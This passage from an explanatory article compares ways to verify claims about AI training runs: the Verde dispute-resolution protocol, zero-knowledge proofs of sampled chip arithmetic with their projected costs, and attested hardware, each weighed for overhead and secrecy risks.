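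Rerunning even one training step of a large model may be too much work for the referee. Verde, the protocol from Arun and colleagues, narrows the dispute to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. They designed it for a customer who hires two or more companies to do the same training and trusts none of them. The referee will accept an honest company's result if at least one company is honest, and a false result otherwise.

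Verde begins by finding the disputed step, but it doesn't halve the range each time. Hashes are so short that each company can send up to about a hundred at once, which takes fewer rounds. With 32 evenly spaced hashes per round, the companies could find the step among 1,024 in two rounds. They save checkpoints only at wide intervals during training and rerun the disputed stretch to get hashes at closer intervals. If each round divides the stretch into $N$ parts, the extra work for each company, as a fraction of the original training, is

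$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{1}{N^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

This is about 5% for $N = 20$ and 1% for $N = 100$. More checkpoints reduce rerunning but take more storage. For the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, 20 checkpoints take a few hundred gigabytes and 100 take a few terabytes.

Verde then treats the disputed step as a chain of operations, covering the forward pass, backward pass and optimiser. The companies hash the inputs and outputs of each operation, and the referee finds the first operation where their records differ. What it does next depends on the difference:

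- If the companies disagree about which operation comes next, the referee checks the model's specification.
- If they disagree about an input, it traces that input back to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation whose output they agreed on.
- If they agree on the inputs but not the output, it recomputes the operation.

Each checkpoint's hash is the root of a Merkle tree over the records of the step that produced it, so a company can't change its account partway through. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The referee might have to see a feed-forward matrix and the numbers that went into it, but not the model's other weights. In Llama 3.1 405B, such a matrix holds 872 million weights, about 0.2% of the model.

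The published measurements cover only parts of the system. On an Apple M3 computer, hashing the weights and optimiser state took about 2.5 seconds for a 1-billion-parameter model and 15 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter one. At the same speed, a 405-billion-parameter model would take nearly 13 minutes, so a large cluster would have to divide up the hashing. Arun and colleagues also measured the slowdown from RepOps, the library that makes results match across chips, but their benchmarks don't include the time or cost of resolving a complete dispute.

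Verde needs RepOps, or something like it, because its search fails without bit-exact results. Suppose two honest companies use different chips and their weights differ in the last bit after step 1. All their later hashes will differ, so the search will lead to step 1 and, within it, to a harmless rounding difference. The referee will side with whichever company's chip rounds the way its own does, or with neither. If one company had cheated at step 700, the search would miss it, because it would stop at step 1. A tolerance can't fix this, because hashes don't show how close two results are.

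Verde doesn't solve the secrecy problem, because both companies need the whole model and dataset, and the referee has the starting weights and the data. In a treaty, the rival state or someone acting for it would take the second company's place. The method might be more useful inside a trusted cluster, where machines from each side could replay a segment and a simple device could resolve any disagreement without releasing the data.

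### Proofs that keep the inputs secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets the prover convince the verifier that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. The proof system turns the calculation into a long list of small equations, called constraints, and the prover shows that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. The proof is a short file that takes a lot of computation to create, but the verifier can check it quickly.

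Existing proof methods would make training about 500,000 times as expensive, according to an estimate that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attribute to Baker and colleagues. For the $53 million Llama run, that would be about $26 trillion. Arun and colleagues say cryptographic proofs in general have an overhead of at least 10,000-fold, and cite a system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a model with 125 million parameters. Proving a whole frontier run is infeasible at either level of overhead.

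Existing systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips did. They use a kind of whole-number arithmetic that never rounds, so developers first have to convert the model's floating-point numbers to a fixed-point format. As a result, the proof can't show that the chips carried out a particular sequence of rounded operations.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove small samples of the chips' actual floating-point arithmetic. The prover makes the commitments described earlier before training starts. During training, it also hashes six sets of values in every layer at every step, including the layer's input and output, and links these hashes in a chain. The network device hashes the traffic between machines, which makes it hard for the prover to invent a consistent set of values for a run that never happened.

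The verifier chooses a secret random number before training and publishes its hash. After the prover completes its chain and the verifier signs the last entry, the verifier reveals the number, which determines what it will check. This keeps the prover from preparing for particular checks and the verifier from changing its selection after seeing the chain.

For each selected step, the prover reloads the weights and replays the step on its own chips. It feeds the resulting values into a public program that checks whether they match the earlier hashes and whether the sampled operations are correct. The program runs on the prover's hardware inside a system that produces a zero-knowledge proof of its result. The verifier receives the proof but never sees the weights, data or intermediate values. The replay still has to be bit-exact, because otherwise the values wouldn't match the hashes.

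Ordinary whole-number arithmetic has a quick test for matrix multiplication. To check that $AB = C$, the verifier picks a random vector $r$ and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

This takes far less work than repeating the multiplication, but in floating-point arithmetic the two sides round differently, so the test would reject correct results. The proposed system instead recomputes a random sample of the entries in $C$. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that 4,605 samples miss every error is about 10^−20, by the sampling formula used earlier for segments.

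Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured only some of the costs they report:

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s |
| Slowdown from hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Projected for optimised software; an earlier version added 1.6–3.3% |
| Total extra cost of training | About 2–10% | Sum of the figures above, applied to a 405-billion-parameter run |
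| Proof of one operation | 20 seconds on 1,024 chips, or about $12 | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |
| Proof of one whole step | 7 hours on 1,024 chips, or about $14,000 | Calculated from the same speed |
| Time until a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | The authors' estimate in June 2026 |

The projected savings come largely from proving only part of the run. In the preprint's example of a run with 100,000 steps, the verifier checks 10,000 single operations, 500 pieces that each cover one layer, 100 that each cover six layers, and ten complete steps. The proofs together would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. Proving a complete step would cost roughly 14 times as much as running it, which costs about $1,000.

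Even that estimate may be too low, because the calculation assumes a step of only 2,048 tokens. A weight's gradient is a sum over every token in the batch, so with 16 million tokens, checking one entry of the gradient would take about 16 million multiplications instead of 2,048. Using the preprint's figure for the work needed per multiplication, proving a complete step would take more than 200 times as much work, unless the verifier sampled parts of the batch as well.

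The estimate also assumes that chips add products one at a time with standard rounding, but the emulation work described earlier showed that tensor cores add eight or sixteen at once and cut off the lowest bits. Engineers would therefore have to write separate checking rules for each type of chip. The preprint lists automating this as an open problem.

The biggest gap is that no one has yet demonstrated a proof of the backward pass. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set a first target of one million parameters, about 400,000 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B has, with gradients that match the chip's in every bit. They call this proof the riskiest part of their plan and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

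Two other problems could delay the project. The attention backward pass needs a faster deterministic version, and engineers need a reliable way to match the bytes on the network to the values in the model. Nvidia's communication library doesn't document a stable format for those bytes, and in a ring they often represent partial sums. The preprint lists thirteen open problems, and its 36-month estimate depends on coordinated progress on them.

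The network device is also a secrecy risk. In the strongest version of the scheme, the device belongs to the auditor and has to read the prover's raw traffic to hash it. The prover would need assurance that only the hashes leave the device. Cankaya's idea of giving the prover a copy of everything the device sends could help.

### Chips that report on themselves

Attested hardware could make replay unnecessary. A protected part of the chip runs only code that both sides have approved and keeps the data hidden. It then signs a statement of what it ran, and the verifier checks the signature. Nvidia already sells chips with such a feature, called Confidential Computing.

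The signature can be trusted only if the chip protects its secret key, since anyone who extracts the key can sign false statements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. Shavit thinks a prover with unlimited physical access could defeat the protections, though most such attacks would damage the chip in ways an inspector could later find. Cankaya adds that rival states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, or even their own.

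Advocates of each approach are pessimistic about the other. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, favour hardware and call cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

The approaches may be used together. For early deployments, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would accept a network card with signed firmware in place of the auditor's own device. They also suggest using secure chips to hash the traffic inside each machine, which a device on the network can't see. Nvidia's current feature has neither the interface nor the speed to do this hashing.
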